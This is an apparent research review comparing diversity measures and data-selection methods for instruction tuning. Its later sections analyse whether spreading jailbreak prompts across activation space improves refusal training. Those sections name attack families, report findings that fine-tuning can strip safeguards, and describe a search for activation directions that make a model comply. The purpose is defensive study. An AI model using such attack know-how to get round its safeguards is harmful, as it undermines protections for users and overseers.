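At both sizes, the gradient score was higher for the better collection, while the embedding score was higher for the worse one. At 50,000, though, the difference in embedding scores was smaller than the standard deviation across five runs. The gap in results is large, but it comes from a single pair of collections, built so that variety in reasoning would not match surface variety. This shows that an embedding score can rank the worse collection higher, but it is little evidence of how often that happens in ordinary data.

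Jung and colleagues argue that gradients group problems by solution method. One of their examples is a problem about three children's Pokémon cards, in which each child's total depends on another's. Its nearest neighbour by embedding is also about Pokémon cards, while its nearest neighbour by gradient is about lemons but has a similar chain of comparisons.

Another possible explanation is the wording of the solutions. In all three examples published by Jung and colleagues, the solution to the gradient neighbour opens with nearly the same phrase as the original solution, while the solution to the embedding neighbour does not. One example pairs a problem about tripling and doubling with one about the colours of fish in a tank, and the shared phrasing is easier to see than any shared method. A gradient describes how to make a particular answer more probable, so answers built on the same template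 may well have similar gradients. Jung and colleagues also chose their example clusters because they were interpretable, and note that many others are hard to analyse.

Jiao and Xiong (2026), in *Effective Synthetic Data Curation Requires Group-Level Signals*, measured how much training on a group of examples changed a model's loss on a reference set, and compared this with the average effect of training on the same examples one at a time. The gap between the two was larger in groups whose gradients varied more, with Spearman correlations of 0.58 to 0.63. The highest correlations for measures that used no gradients were 0.48 for the Vendi score and 0.57 for how well the text compresses.

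Examples that pull a model in different directions partly cancel out, which can't be seen by scoring each one separately. But a large gap shows only that the examples interact, and the interaction can help or hurt. These correlations therefore aren't evidence that groups with varied gradients train better models. Jiao and Xiong also used a different formula from G-Vendi, measuring variety as the average squared distance of gradients from their mean.

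### NovelSum and the choice of formula

Yang and colleagues compared diversity formulas within a single space. The vectors they call embeddings are activations from the last layer of the model they were about to train, rather than the output of a separate encoder. They averaged these activations over tokens. They tested 11 existing measures on their 53 sets of general instructions. Some measures failed, and the failures are informative because 24 of the sets consisted of repeated examples.

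The two lexical measures did worst, with Spearman correlations of −0.16 and −0.17. One is the type-token ratio, the share of distinct words in each example, averaged over the set. This average cannot detect duplicate examples. One example repeated 10,000 times scored 0.887, higher than the 0.870 for 10,000 examples drawn at random.

Mean cosine distance reached 0.67, but it similarly fails to detect repeated examples. The mean distance was 0.634 both for random sets and for sets of 100 examples repeated 100 times each, because distances between unrelated examples dominate the average. The distance from each example to its nearest neighbour is too sensitive to repetition. It fell almost to zero as soon as every example had a duplicate, so it could not distinguish 5,000 distinct examples from 50.

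Other measures score how well a set represents the pool it came from. Partition entropy, for example, divides the pool into clusters and measures how evenly the set is spread over them. It correlated with results at 0.80, but it undervalued sets chosen by farthest-point sampling, which produced good models. Distance measures tended to undervalue sets that drew heavily on crowded regions, which also produced good models. Yang and colleagues attribute this to uneven density. Mathematics and code problems lie close together in the space, yet a model can learn different things from two neighbouring problems.

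Their own measure, NovelSum, adds up the distances between examples with two corrections:

$$\text{NovelSum}=\sum_{i}\sum_{j\neq i}\frac{\sigma_j^{\beta}\,d_{ij}}{r_{ij}^{\alpha}},\qquad \sigma_j=\Big(\sum_{m\in B_j}d_{jm}\Big)^{-1}$$

Here $d_{ij}$ is the cosine distance between examples $i$ and $j$, and $r_{ij}$ is the rank of $j$ among the neighbours of $i$. With $\alpha=1$, the nearest neighbour gets a weight of 1, the next 1/2, and so on, so in a set of 10,000 examples the nearest hundred neighbours account for about half of the total weight. The factor $\sigma_j$ measures the density around example $j$. It is large when the examples in $B_j$, the ten nearest to $j$ in the whole pool, are close to $j$.

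Suppose two coding problems are 0.1 apart in a region where neighbours are typically 0.05 apart, and two essay requests are 0.4 apart in a region where neighbours are typically 0.2 apart. By plain distance, the essay requests differ four times as much as the coding problems. Yang and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.5, which multiplies the coding distance by about 1.41 and the essay distance by about 0.71, so the essay requests differ only twice as much. With $\beta=1$, the two pairs would differ equally.

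NovelSum's scores correlated strongly with chat performance (Spearman 0.95, Pearson 0.98). The Spearman correlation fell to 0.89 without the density factor, still above the 0.85 of the best existing measures, and to 0.31 without the weighting by rank. Most of the gain therefore comes from giving near neighbours more weight, and the case for correcting for density is weaker. The density correction is also sensitive to $\beta$, since raising it from 0.5 to 1 lowered the correlation to 0.62.

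Yang and colleagues designed NovelSum after seeing where other measures failed on these same sets, so the 0.95 is probably optimistic. A second experiment, with 25 sets and Qwen-2.5-7B, is a better check, although it reused the same pool and selection rules. The average of the Pearson and Spearman correlations in it was 0.90 for NovelSum, 0.76 for the best alternative, and 0.60 for the Vendi score.

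Much of this success comes from detecting repeated examples and weak sources. Among the five selection rules that draw on the same clean pool, it is less clear which formula works best. For LLaMA-3-8B, NovelSum's ranking of the five correlates at 0.9 with the results, against 0.1 for the Vendi score. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the correlations are 0.7 for NovelSum and 0.9 for the Vendi score. One reason for the difference is that Repr Filter did worse than random selection for LLaMA but better for Qwen. The best formula for comparing such similar rules may therefore depend on the model.

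### Topics, tags and tokens

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Macro to Micro*, controlled diversity while building training sets instead of scoring finished ones. They gathered 117,000 instructions, had one model write all the answers to even out quality, and varied the number of topics, tags or tokens in sets of fixed size. Topics are clusters of text embeddings. Tags are short labels that a language model assigns to each text, such as its subject or intent, so they work like a machine-made taxonomy. They counted only tokens of middling frequency, since very common tokens carry little meaning and very rare ones are often names or typing errors.

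They applied each method once to the instructions and once to the answers, at three dataset sizes and usually seven levels of diversity, and trained Llama-2-7B on each resulting set. A judge model compared each trained model's replies to chat prompts with those of a model trained on 10,000 random examples. A score of 50 means the two are equally good. The table shows the change in score, in points, from the least to the most diverse set, according to a fitted line.

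| What varies | 10,000 examples | 20,000 examples | 30,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topics of instructions | +2.4 | +1.7 | +1.5 |
| Tags of instructions | +4.9 | +3.8 | +2.1 |
| Tokens of instructions | −5.5 | −2.8 | −1.8 |
| Topics of answers | +0.7 | +1.0 | +0.6 |
| Tags of answers | +3.6 | +1.7 | +2.0 |
| Tokens of answers | +5.4 | +6.7 | +10.1 |

Tags did better than embedding clusters in every comparison, which fits Jung and colleagues' finding that labelled skills predict mathematics performance better than text embeddings do. Varied tokens in the answers helped most, while varied tokens in the instructions did harm. Li, Li and colleagues explain the benefit by noting that training normally computes the loss only on the answers. Gradients depend on the answers for the same reason, so this result may help explain why G-Vendi does well, though the researchers did not measure gradients.

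Each line's percentages are relative to the most diversity that its method could reach in the pool, so a steeper line does not mean that a unit of token diversity improves results more than a unit of topic diversity. The judge was the same model that wrote the training answers, so it may have given higher scores to models whose answers resembled its own. Li, Li and colleagues report that its judgments were the opposite of GPT-4 Turbo's only 8 percent of the time and that other judges gave similar results.

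Answer length could also explain the results. Across the sets of 10,000, average answer length had a Pearson correlation of 0.73 with the score, higher than any diversity measure. But when Li, Li and colleagues held answers to about 500 tokens, more varied tokens still went with better results. The benefit also appeared with Llama-2-70B and Llama-3-8B, but disappeared when they counted whole words instead of the model's own tokens. They take this as a sign that the measure has to match the way the model processes text, but if varied vocabulary caused the benefit, counting words should have worked too.

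They also computed standard diversity measures on the finished sets. Mean embedding distance tracked the score poorly, with a Pearson correlation of 0.11 for instructions and −0.44 for answers. The entropy of the answers' tokens tracked it better, at 0.58.

### Judging space and formula separately

These results don't conflict, because each diversity score combines a space, such as embeddings or gradients, with a formula, and either can be the reason a score performs poorly. Yang and colleagues measured diversity in activations, and the Spearman correlations of their non-lexical measures ranged from 0.67 to 0.95 depending on the formula. In Jung and colleagues' mathematics experiment, applying the Vendi formula to gradients instead of text embeddings raised the correlation from 0.75 to 0.90. A better formula can raise the correlation considerably within the same space, so a poor result for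 mean distance doesn't show that the space itself is a poor choice.

How much the formula matters also depends on the datasets. When Jung and colleagues measured diversity in text embeddings, mean distance predicted mathematics results as well as the Vendi score did. Mean distance handles exact copies worst, and they had lowered diversity by adding similar examples rather than large numbers of copies. The two studies also use different versions of the Vendi score. Yang and colleagues chose one that gives more weight to rare directions in the data.

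Log determinant distance, which compares a dataset with a maximally diverse reference set, has also tracked results in more than one space. *Diversity Measurement and Subset Selection for Instruction Tuning Datasets* reports that it correlates with instruction-following performance when computed on gradients. Yang and colleagues computed a version of it on activations and found a Spearman correlation of 0.75. The two studies used different datasets and tests, so their results don't show which space suits the formula better.

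High correlations across only a few datasets add little evidence. *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text* (2026) reports a Pearson correlation of 0.973 between its diversity score and accuracy on school mathematics problems across seven synthetic datasets. With so few datasets, the 95 percent interval runs from about 0.82 to nearly 1, which includes the correlations for both G-Vendi and NovelSum.

None of these studies ran a direct test, which would compute several formulas, including the Vendi score and NovelSum, in text embeddings, activations and gradients for the same few dozen training sets. G-Vendi is the best-supported choice for mathematical reasoning, where Jung and colleagues compared it with a strong encoder on the same data. For general chat, NovelSum on activations has the strongest correlation, but none of these studies compared it with gradient-based scores.

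### No jailbreaks among the tests

None of these correlation studies measured how models respond to harmful requests or jailbreaks. They measured accuracy on mathematics and language inference, the quality of chat replies, and, in Jiao and Xiong's case, loss on a reference set. *Less is Enough* comes closest, since it correlates diversity with skill at detecting toxic text, but a model can learn to label toxic text without learning to refuse a harmful request. Its baselines include Prismatic Synthesis, the data-generation method that Jung and colleagues built on gradient clusters.

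*Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, by Schaffelder and Gatt, examines adversarial robustness after fine-tuning, which is closer to safety behaviour. It finds that both human-written and synthetic data can remove a model's safeguards. But it studies the diversity of the synthetic data's sources, so it does not test whether a diversity score in any of these spaces predicts which safeguards survive.

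## Does choosing data by representation beat random choice in instruction tuning?

Models trained on selected examples score nearly ten points higher than models trained on random ones in some experiments, and the same or lower in others. Most of these experiments select examples for relevance to a target, not for diversity, so they test something different from the correlation studies. The researcher starts with a few examples of the test task, called queries, and searches a large pool for similar ones. A representation space that is good for this search may still be poor for measuring how varied a set is.

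### Three representations, one selection rule

*A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues, 2026) compared representations while keeping the selection rule fixed. Earlier methods had each combined a representation with a different selection rule, pool or budget (the number of examples to select), so it was hard to tell which part made the difference. The study used a pool of about 198,000 examples from Tulu V2, an open collection of instruction data, and selected for five targets: reasoning puzzles (BBH), programming (Codex), school mathematics (GSM8K), reading questions in nine languages (TyDiQA) and exam questions from many subjects (MMLU-Pro). The query sets for these targets were small, from 8 examples for GSM8K to 81 for BBH.

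The researchers took text embeddings from GTR-T5, a sentence encoder. For activations, they used RDS+, which takes a weighted average of the hidden states of the model they were about to train. Each token's weight is proportional to its position, so the hundredth token counts a hundred times as much as the first.

The gradients came from LESS, a 2024 method for finding training examples that lower the loss on a target. LESS begins with a short round of training on random examples (10,000 here) and saves a checkpoint after each pass through them. At each checkpoint $t$, it computes the gradient $g_t(q)$ of the loss on a query $q$, and the update $u_t(z)$ that the optimizer would make after seeing a candidate $z$. The update differs from the plain gradient because Adam, a common optimizer, rescales each component according to its recent history. To keep the vectors manageable, LESS trains only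 a small set of added parameters and projects each vector at random, here to 8,192 numbers. The similarity of candidate and query is

$$\text{Inf}(q,z)=\sum_t \bar\eta_t\,\cos\big(g_t(q),\,u_t(z)\big)$$

where $\bar\eta_t$ is the average learning rate before checkpoint $t$.

The round-robin selection rule takes each query in turn, adds the most similar example left in the pool, and repeats the cycle until the budget runs out. Every query therefore gets an equal share of the set.

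### Distance from the target, loss and task scores

To test whether distance predicts results, Nayak and colleagues used the selection rule to rank the whole pool from closest to farthest, then split the ranking into ten bands. They trained Llama 2 7B separately on 500 examples from each band. With LESS, the loss on the queries rose steadily with distance on all five targets. With RDS+ and text embeddings, distance correlated weakly or inconsistently with loss, and the farthest band sometimes gave the lowest loss.

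Each of these correlations comes from only ten models, but the link between gradient distance and loss appeared again with four other base models and with a second pool. That link partly follows from how the gradient method works, because LESS estimates how far an example will lower the loss on the queries, and the researchers measured the loss on those same queries. The result is useful confirmation that the estimate works, but the other two representations were not designed to predict loss.

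Lower loss did not reliably lead to better task scores. Gradient distance correlated strongly with scores on four of the five targets. Yet in the closest band, text embeddings gave better scores than LESS on four of the five, despite a much higher loss. When the researchers divided the closest band into ten again, gradient distance still tracked loss, but task scores hardly differed. Gradient distance could therefore separate good regions of the pool from bad ones, but was little help in choosing among the closest examples.

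The researchers next selected sets of 500 to 10,000 examples and trained three models for each size and method. LESS had the lowest loss at every size. It also gave the best task scores on BBH, TyDiQA and MMLU-Pro, while RDS+ was best on GSM8K. Random sets usually did worse when small, but they often matched or beat RDS+ and text embeddings as the sets grew. On MMLU-Pro, one newer model, Qwen3 4B, did better with no instruction tuning than after training on any of the selected sets, which is visible only if the comparison includes the model before tuning.

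The ranking changed when the pool was 200,000 examples from Dolci Instruct, a more recent collection. There, RDS+ and text embeddings matched or beat LESS on BBH, Codex and GSM8K, and LESS kept a consistent lead only on TyDiQA. Example length may explain some of the differences. In the first pool, LESS chose shorter examples than the other two methods, and Nayak and colleagues suspect that longer examples helped RDS+ and text embeddings at larger budgets.

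The researchers also tested variety in selection by keeping LESS as the representation and comparing round-robin with LESS's original rule. That rule scores each candidate by its similarity to the nearest query and picks the highest-scoring ones. It did consistently worse on three of the five targets, perhaps because its choices clustered around a few queries. At larger budgets, the best rules included one that gives less weight to candidates with many near-duplicates. With the second pool, no rule had a consistent advantage. Spreading examples over the queries of a known target can therefore help, but this doesn't show that spreading them over the whole pool would help with an unknown target.

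### Hidden states in a pool of millions

Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced RDS+ in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, where they tested selection methods on much larger pools. They gathered the 5.8 million examples from which Tulu 2's makers had drawn their training data, and selected 10,000 for each of seven tasks, first from a random 200,000 and then from all 5.8 million. The table gives Llama 2 7B's average score over the seven tasks. "Balanced random" means drawing equally from each source dataset.

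| Method | Pool of 200,000 | Pool of 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 40.9 | 40.7 |
| Balanced random | 42.2 | 41.1 |
| Text embeddings (GTR) | 42.1 | 46.4 |
| Text embeddings (NV-Embed) | 42.7 | 41.6 |
| Gradients (LESS) | 44.2 | too costly to run |
| Hidden states (RDS+) | 46.4 | 50.5 |

RDS+ clearly beats random selection on average, but its lead varies by benchmark. With the full pool, it scored 33.9 on GSM8K against 17.4 for random selection, and 53.5 against 15.1 on AlpacaEval, which rates chat replies. It led by less than one point on BBH and on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Without AlpacaEval, its average lead falls from 9.8 points to 5.0. The scores for random selection are averages of three runs, while the other methods were each run once. The two encoders differ by almost five points on the full pool, which is more than many of the gaps between spaces, so a result for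 one encoder is weak evidence about text embeddings in general.

Ivison and colleagues used each method to select 326,000 examples for all seven tasks at once. RDS+ scored 50.9, balanced random selection 47.5 and plain random selection 44.5. Balancing by source is a simple form of diverse selection that uses labels instead of vectors, and it gained three points over plain random selection with almost no extra computation. Of the more elaborate methods, only RDS+ and the GTR embeddings did better than balanced random selection. RDS+ had a smaller advantage with a newer pool and a stronger model, scoring 76.1 against 74.7 for balanced random selection with 939,000 examples from the Tulu 3 pool and Llama 3.1 8B.

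These figures are for queries taken from the test tasks. Ivison and colleagues also tried queries from Arena Hard, a set of difficult chat requests. This worked nearly as well with the Tulu 2 pool, at 50.4. With the Tulu 3 pool, the average fell to 67.3, more than seven points below random selection, although AlpacaEval improved. Selecting for the wrong target can therefore be worse than selecting at random, which is a serious risk when the target is an attack nobody has seen yet.

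Selection also takes compute. By the usual estimate, a model with $N$ parameters uses $2N$ operations to read a token and $6N$ to train on it. Two passes of training therefore take $12N$ operations per token, six times as many as reading it once. If all examples are equally long, reading 5.8 million of them takes as much compute as training on about 970,000 for two passes. Ivison and colleagues found that, with this compute included, RDS+ beat random selection only when they selected roughly 326,000 examples or more. For smaller sets, training on more random data would have worked better for the same total compute.

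### The case for random selection

*Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known argument for random selection. It retested six selection methods on two large pools, OpenHermes 2.5 (about a million examples, mostly synthetic) and WildChat (about 440,000 English conversations between users and ChatGPT). Models trained on 10,000 examples chosen by each method were compared with models trained on five random draws. The table gives average scores over six measures for two of the methods. DiverseEvol selects for diversity directly, by farthest-point sampling in the vector space of the partly trained model.

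| Pool and model | Five random sets | DiverseEvol | LESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes, Qwen2-7B | 57.0 to 59.3 | 59.6 | 55.5 |
| OpenHermes, Llama3-8B | 51.6 to 54.0 | 53.5 | 50.8 |
| WildChat, Qwen2-7B | 58.5 to 59.6 | 59.7 | 53.8 |
| WildChat, Llama3-8B | 52.8 to 54.4 | 52.1 | 53.5 |

DiverseEvol slightly exceeded the best random set twice, fell within the random range once and fell below it once. This is weak evidence for choosing data by diversity in activations, but the test wasn't quite fair to the method. To save memory, Xia and colleagues picked each round's new examples all at once instead of one by one, so two near-copies could both enter if both were far from the earlier choices. LESS was at a greater disadvantage because it depends on information about a specific task, which its target of 1,000 random examples from the pool did not provide.

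Xia and colleagues also report that no method was significantly better than random selection, with p-values of 0.30 or more. Their test compares scores across benchmarks that differ so much in difficulty that scores range from about 35 to above 80 percent, so it would probably miss a consistent gain of a point or two. Their comparison with five random draws is more informative, and most methods scored within or below the range of those draws.

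They concluded that diversity matters more than quality, because most methods that rank examples by quality improved when applied within k-means clusters. For example, the score for selecting by cross-entropy rose from 47.6 to 52.5 with Llama3-8B on OpenHermes. But the random sets averaged 53.0 in the same test, and every clustered quality method stayed below the random average on both models, so clustering only partly offset the harm from ranking by quality. Choosing long examples within clusters beat all five random sets for Llama3-8B on both pools, but not for Qwen2-7B.

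Ivison and colleagues later found that RDS+ beats random selection on larger pools, given queries from the test tasks. But in *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection*, Shu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tried RDS+ on two million examples that a company had used to train its own model, and the advantage disappeared. Averaged over five runs, RDS+ scored 82.60 and random selection 82.58 with 70,000 examples. With 100,000, they scored 82.28 and 82.55.

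Shu and colleagues trace the problem to the geometry of hidden states, in which a few directions dominate every comparison. Their remedy is whitening. If $\bar e$ is the mean of the vectors, and $U$ and $\Lambda$ hold the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of their covariance matrix, each vector $e$ becomes

$$\tilde e=(e-\bar e)\,U\Lambda^{-1/2}$$

so that all directions have equal variance. They keep only the leading directions. Selection with whitened vectors scored 83.96 and 83.86 at the two budgets, more than a point above random and slightly above the 83.25 from training on the whole pool. The hidden states therefore contained useful information that plain cosine similarity failed to use.

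### A coverage rule that runs out after five examples

*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for comparing data selection methods under the same conditions. For instruction tuning, each method scores 200,000 examples from the Tulu 3 pool against a target task, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trains on the top 10,000. Averaged over MMLU, GSM8K and BBH, RDS+ scored 63.0, random selection 61.8 and LESS 61.2. LESS did worse here than in the experiments of Nayak and colleagues, perhaps partly because taking the top of a single list doesn't balance the queries as round-robin selection does.

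*Unifying and Optimizing Data Values for Selection via Sequential Decision-Making* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used this benchmark to test a coverage-based selection rule called BipCov. BipCov links each of 100 queries to its 200 nearest examples in the pool and counts a query as covered once the selected set contains one of them. It repeatedly adds the example that covers the most uncovered queries. Over three training seeds, BipCov scored 63.9, RDS+ 62.9 and random selection 62.8.

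The gain can hardly come from coverage. With the hidden states that Chi and colleagues used, the rule had covered every query after 2 examples for MMLU, 1 for GSM8K and 5 for BBH. It chose the rest of the 10,000 examples by their average similarity to the queries. This is nearly the same procedure as Rep-Sim, an existing baseline that uses the same kind of hidden state and scored 62.0 in a single run. The difference of almost two points probably comes from another detail, such as how the researchers formatted the queries, or from noise.

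Chi and colleagues also compared representations within BipCov, using one seed each. Text embeddings from BGE, an encoder trained for document search, scored 63.6, and those from the larger Qwen3-Emb-8B scored 63.7. Position-weighted hidden states, as used in RDS+, scored 62.9, and random selection scored 62.1. They conclude that retrieval encoders are better than the model's own hidden states, but the lead is under one point, and only three of the six encoders beat the hidden states. Hidden states from the last token also reached 63.9 in the three-seed experiment, so the choice of token mattered about as much as the choice between hidden states and text embeddings.

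### Why the budget and the pool decide the outcome

A targeted method's advantage over random selection depends on how many relevant examples the pool contains. If 2,000 examples in a pool of 200,000 are relevant to the target, a perfect method with a budget of 500 selects 500 relevant examples, while a random draw contains about 5. With a budget of 10,000, the perfect method has to fill four-fifths of the set with irrelevant examples, while a random draw contains about 100 relevant ones, which may be enough for the model to learn much of what it can from such examples. A pool of 5.8 million with the same mixture would contain 58,000 relevant examples, more than enough to fill the larger budget. This fits the GSM8K results of Ivison and colleagues, where RDS+ rose from 20.9 to 33.9 with the larger pool and random selection stayed at about 17.

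Nayak and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation for why random selection catches up as the budget $B$ grows. They prove an upper limit on how much better the best possible set can do than a random one. The main term in this limit that depends on $B$ shrinks in proportion to $B^{-1/d}$, where $d$ is the dimension of the space. But at their dimension of 8,192, raising the budget from 500 to 10,000 shrinks that term by less than 0.04 percent. The theorem can explain the trend only if the data vary along far fewer dimensions, which the researchers think is possible. It also assumes that the training loss is strongly convex, which is not true of language models.

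How much diverse selection helps depends mainly on how redundant the pool is. For instance, two very large pools could each contain 100 kinds of example. In the even pool, every kind makes up 1 percent, while in the redundant pool, one kind makes up 90 percent and the other 99 share the rest equally. A perfect rule for diverse selection would cover all 100 kinds with 100 examples from either pool. The table shows how many kinds a random draw covers on average.

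| Examples drawn | Even pool | Redundant pool |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63 | 11 |
| 500 | 99 | 40 |
| 5,000 | 100 | 99 |

In the even pool, the diverse rule has almost no advantage left over random selection at 500 examples. In the redundant pool, it still covers more than twice as many kinds with 500 examples, and random selection needs about 5,000 to catch up. Whether the extra kinds improve the model depends on whether the tests involve them.

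Redundancy also hurts methods that score examples one at a time. Chi and colleagues define the curvature $c$ of a pool by comparing how much an example helps on its own with how much it adds when the rest of the pool is already present. Curvature is 0 if every example adds as much to the rest of the pool as it does alone, and 1 if the pool contains an exact duplicate that adds nothing. Assuming that each added example helps less as the set grows, they prove that, for several common value scores, ranking examples by score achieves at least $(1-c)^2$ of the best possible result. This guarantee falls to a quarter at $c=0.5$ and to zero at $c=1$. It describes the worst case, so such a ranking may still do well in practice.

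However, careful selection doesn't always gain much over random choice, even when the pool is redundant. In Shu and colleagues' experiment, training on a random 3.5 percent of the two million examples came within 0.7 points of training on all of them, so the random sample already contained nearly everything useful for those tests.

The quality of the rare examples also matters. If 20 of the 99 rare kinds in the redundant pool are garbled or wrong, they make up about 2 percent of a random draw but 20 percent of a perfectly diverse set of 100. A rule that favours unusual examples can then do worse than random choice, and a larger pool gives it more bad examples to select. Ivison and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they selected the examples to which the model assigned the lowest probability. The average score was 34.2 with the pool of 200,000, well below random selection, and fell to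 30.4 with the pool of 5.8 million.

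## Does spreading examples across a model's activations improve resistance to jailbreaks?

In instruction tuning, selecting examples by their activations worked best when researchers knew the target task and could search for examples similar to it. Researchers can't search for examples similar to an attack that doesn't exist yet, so the natural alternative for safety data is to spread the examples widely across activation space. Two experiments have tried this using the activations themselves rather than SAE features. In both, models trained on the selected data resisted attacks better than models trained on randomly chosen data. The improvement in the first experiment is small enough to be chance, and the improvement in the second is large but may not be mainly due to diversity.

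### The AutoSkill experiment

Kang and colleagues applied their method, AutoSkill, to their 1,494 jailbreak prompts from 32 papers published between November 2022 and November 2024, with one attack family per paper. They chose sets of 50 to 100 prompts by farthest-point sampling on the 25 principal components of layer-15 activations from Mistral-7B-Instruct, a model with little safety training. They compared these with random sets of the same sizes from the same pool.

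The researchers paired each selected prompt with one of 20 stock refusals, so the style of answer was the same in both arms. They also added two harmless requests for each jailbreak, which brought the total to 300 training examples at the largest budget. They trained the Mistral model on each set and tested it on two collections of 2,000 adversarial prompts. One collection came from WildJailbreak, and each prompt in the other combines two to five named tactics, such as role-play and obfuscation. GPT-4.1 graded the answers on the StrongReject scale, where 0 is an explicit refusal and 1 is the worst score. The table counts the answers that scored 0.

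| Jailbreaks in training | WildJailbreak, AutoSkill | WildJailbreak, random | Combined tactics, AutoSkill | Combined tactics, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 141 | 125 | 174 | 169 |
| 60 | 388 | 376 | 382 | 363 |
| 70 | 402 | 379 | 540 | 515 |
| 80 | 437 | 402 | 690 | 660 |
| 90 | 452 | 437 | 824 | 795 |
| 100 | 498 | 461 | 940 | 905 |

AutoSkill had more refusals in all twelve comparisons, by 5 to 37. The average lead was 23, or 1.2 percent of the test prompts. An evasive answer that scores slightly above 0 counts the same as a detailed harmful one, so the answers not counted as refusals are not all unsafe. Kang and colleagues report no test on harmless requests, so some of the extra refusals could come from a greater tendency to refuse any request.

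### Twelve wins from six pairs of models

The widest gap is 498 against 461, on WildJailbreak with 100 jailbreaks in training. If the two results are treated as independent, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{2000\,(0.249\times0.751+0.2305\times0.7695)}\approx 27$$

so the gap is about 1.4 standard errors. None of the other eleven gaps is larger by this measure.

But both models answered the same prompts, so the prompts that both refused cancel out. Suppose there were 400 of these. The AutoSkill model would then have refused 98 prompts that the random one didn't, and the random one 61 that the AutoSkill model didn't. The standard error would fall to $\sqrt{98+61}\approx12.6$, and the same gap of 37 would be 2.9 standard errors. The overlap is probably considerable, because Chang and colleagues found that models trained from the same base model tend to fail on the same prompts.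 Kang and colleagues give only totals, so the actual overlap is unknown.

Pairing does not remove noise from training. Among the 150 models of Chang and colleagues, the order of the fine-tuning examples accounted for about 19 percent of the variance in how often models failed. The size of this noise in the AutoSkill experiment is unknown because Kang and colleagues report neither repeated training runs nor repeated random draws. A standard deviation of 2 percentage points, for example, would be 40 refusals on a test of 2,000 prompts. The standard deviation of the difference between two models would then be 57 refusals, which is more than any gap in the table.

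Chance would produce twelve wins in a row once in 4,096 attempts if the comparisons were independent, but each pair of models supplies two of them, one per test, which leaves six pairs and odds of one in 64. The training sets probably overlap too. Farthest-point sampling adds one prompt at a time, so if it always starts from the same prompt, the set of 60 contains the set of 50, and a lucky early choice helps at every budget. If the random sets also grew from a single draw, which the paper doesn't specify, an unlucky start would hurt all of them, and the twelve wins could be little more evidence than a single win.

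### Ten more random prompts

Increasing the random set from 50 to 60 jailbreaks added 251 refusals on WildJailbreak, nearly seven times the largest gain from selection. The larger set also had 20 more harmless examples, but the jump is still strange because 20 percent more data tripled the refusals, while the next ten jailbreaks added only three refusals. The jump looks more like a threshold in training, perhaps from an extra update step, than an effect of the content of those ten prompts. Near such a threshold, small chance differences in training could greatly change the number of refusals.

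The benefit of selection can also be measured by how many fewer prompts it needs to match random sampling. On WildJailbreak, AutoSkill's sets of 70 and 80 did exactly as well as random sets of 80 and 90, so selection saved ten prompts. On the combined tactics, interpolating between set sizes gives a saving of fewer than three prompts at every size from 50 to 90. These savings matter little when the pool holds 1,494 prompts and the answers are stock phrases. Selection might still be useful when each answer needs an expert, or when over-refusal limits the size of the set.

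Kang and colleagues describe the gains as most pronounced at low budgets, but on both tests the gap was widest at a budget of 100, the largest they tried. The experiment therefore doesn't show where the advantage would disappear.

### Do attack families overlap?

Kang and colleagues claim more broadly that covering activations works better than covering surface categories. Testing this would require a set balanced across the 32 families and another spread out in text embeddings, but their safety experiment includes neither. Their only experiment with text embeddings was on mathematics, and in it they trained on one cluster at a time instead of spreading the examples across clusters. A balanced set might well have done nearly as well as one chosen by activations. If the families were equally large, a random draw of 50 prompts would miss six or seven of them on average, while a balanced draw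 would include all 32.

The case against surface categories therefore depends on the plot in which attack families overlap. However, *TERM* (2026) plots activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and finds that some families form fairly distinct clusters, while others overlap with one another or with harmless prompts. It treats such plots as qualitative evidence only.

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, found that jailbreak families formed clear clusters in four chat models. They subtracted the activation for a request without a jailbreak from the activation for the same request with one. This removes much of the request's subject matter, which may be why the families separate better than those of Kang and colleagues.

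Jailbreak types that form separate clusters can still share a mechanism. Ball and colleagues averaged these differences to get one vector per jailbreak type, then subtracted that vector from the model's activations as it answered jailbreaks that had previously worked. Whichever type the vector came from, the average success rate across types fell from 100 percent to 14 percent or less. Subtracting random vectors of the same length only reduced it to 57 to 71 percent. Farthest-point sampling might select several such types because they lie far apart, even though a defence against one would help against the others.

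Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, found less overlap between attacks than AutoSkill did. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, to predict whether a jailbreak would succeed. On attack methods left out of training, mean accuracy was typically under 70 percent, and many probes did worse than guessing. The exception was a Mistral model, where probes transferred consistently better. AutoSkill also used a Mistral model, though a different one, so the overlap it found may not be typical.

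A preliminary experiment by Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Beyond the Support*, helps reconcile these findings. They trained AlphaSteer, an existing defence that adjusts activations while the model runs, on a growing list of attack families. The table gives StrongReject scores for Mistral-7B as percentages, where lower is safer.

| Families in training | AutoDAN | GPTFuzz | PAIR | TAP | FewShot |
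|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 74.7 | 51.3 | 62.9 | 65.5 | 40.6 |
| GCG | 35.8 | 27.1 | 38.5 | 41.3 | 18.8 |
| GCG, AutoDAN | 1.9 | 24.4 | 37.5 | 38.4 | 16.7 |
| GCG, AutoDAN, GPTFuzz | 1.5 | 4.2 | 35.7 | 36.7 | 16.4 |
| All six | 1.8 | 3.4 | 7.8 | 7.2 | 6.8 |

Training on GCG alone cut the scores for the other five attack families by nearly half. Adding AutoDAN almost eliminated AutoDAN's successes but barely helped against the families still missing, and adding GPTFuzz had the same effect for GPTFuzz. Attacks therefore seem to share a component that a model can learn from one family, while it has to learn the rest of the protection family by family. This favours training on many families, but it doesn't show that distance in activation space is the best way to choose them.

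### Covering activations without any prompts

The main method of Chen and colleagues starts from the activations of harmful requests that the model refuses, and needs no jailbreak prompts. It searches for directions that make the model comply when added to these activations. A small network then learns to push the altered activations back toward refusal. The two steps alternate, so each new search looks for activations that the current network can't correct.

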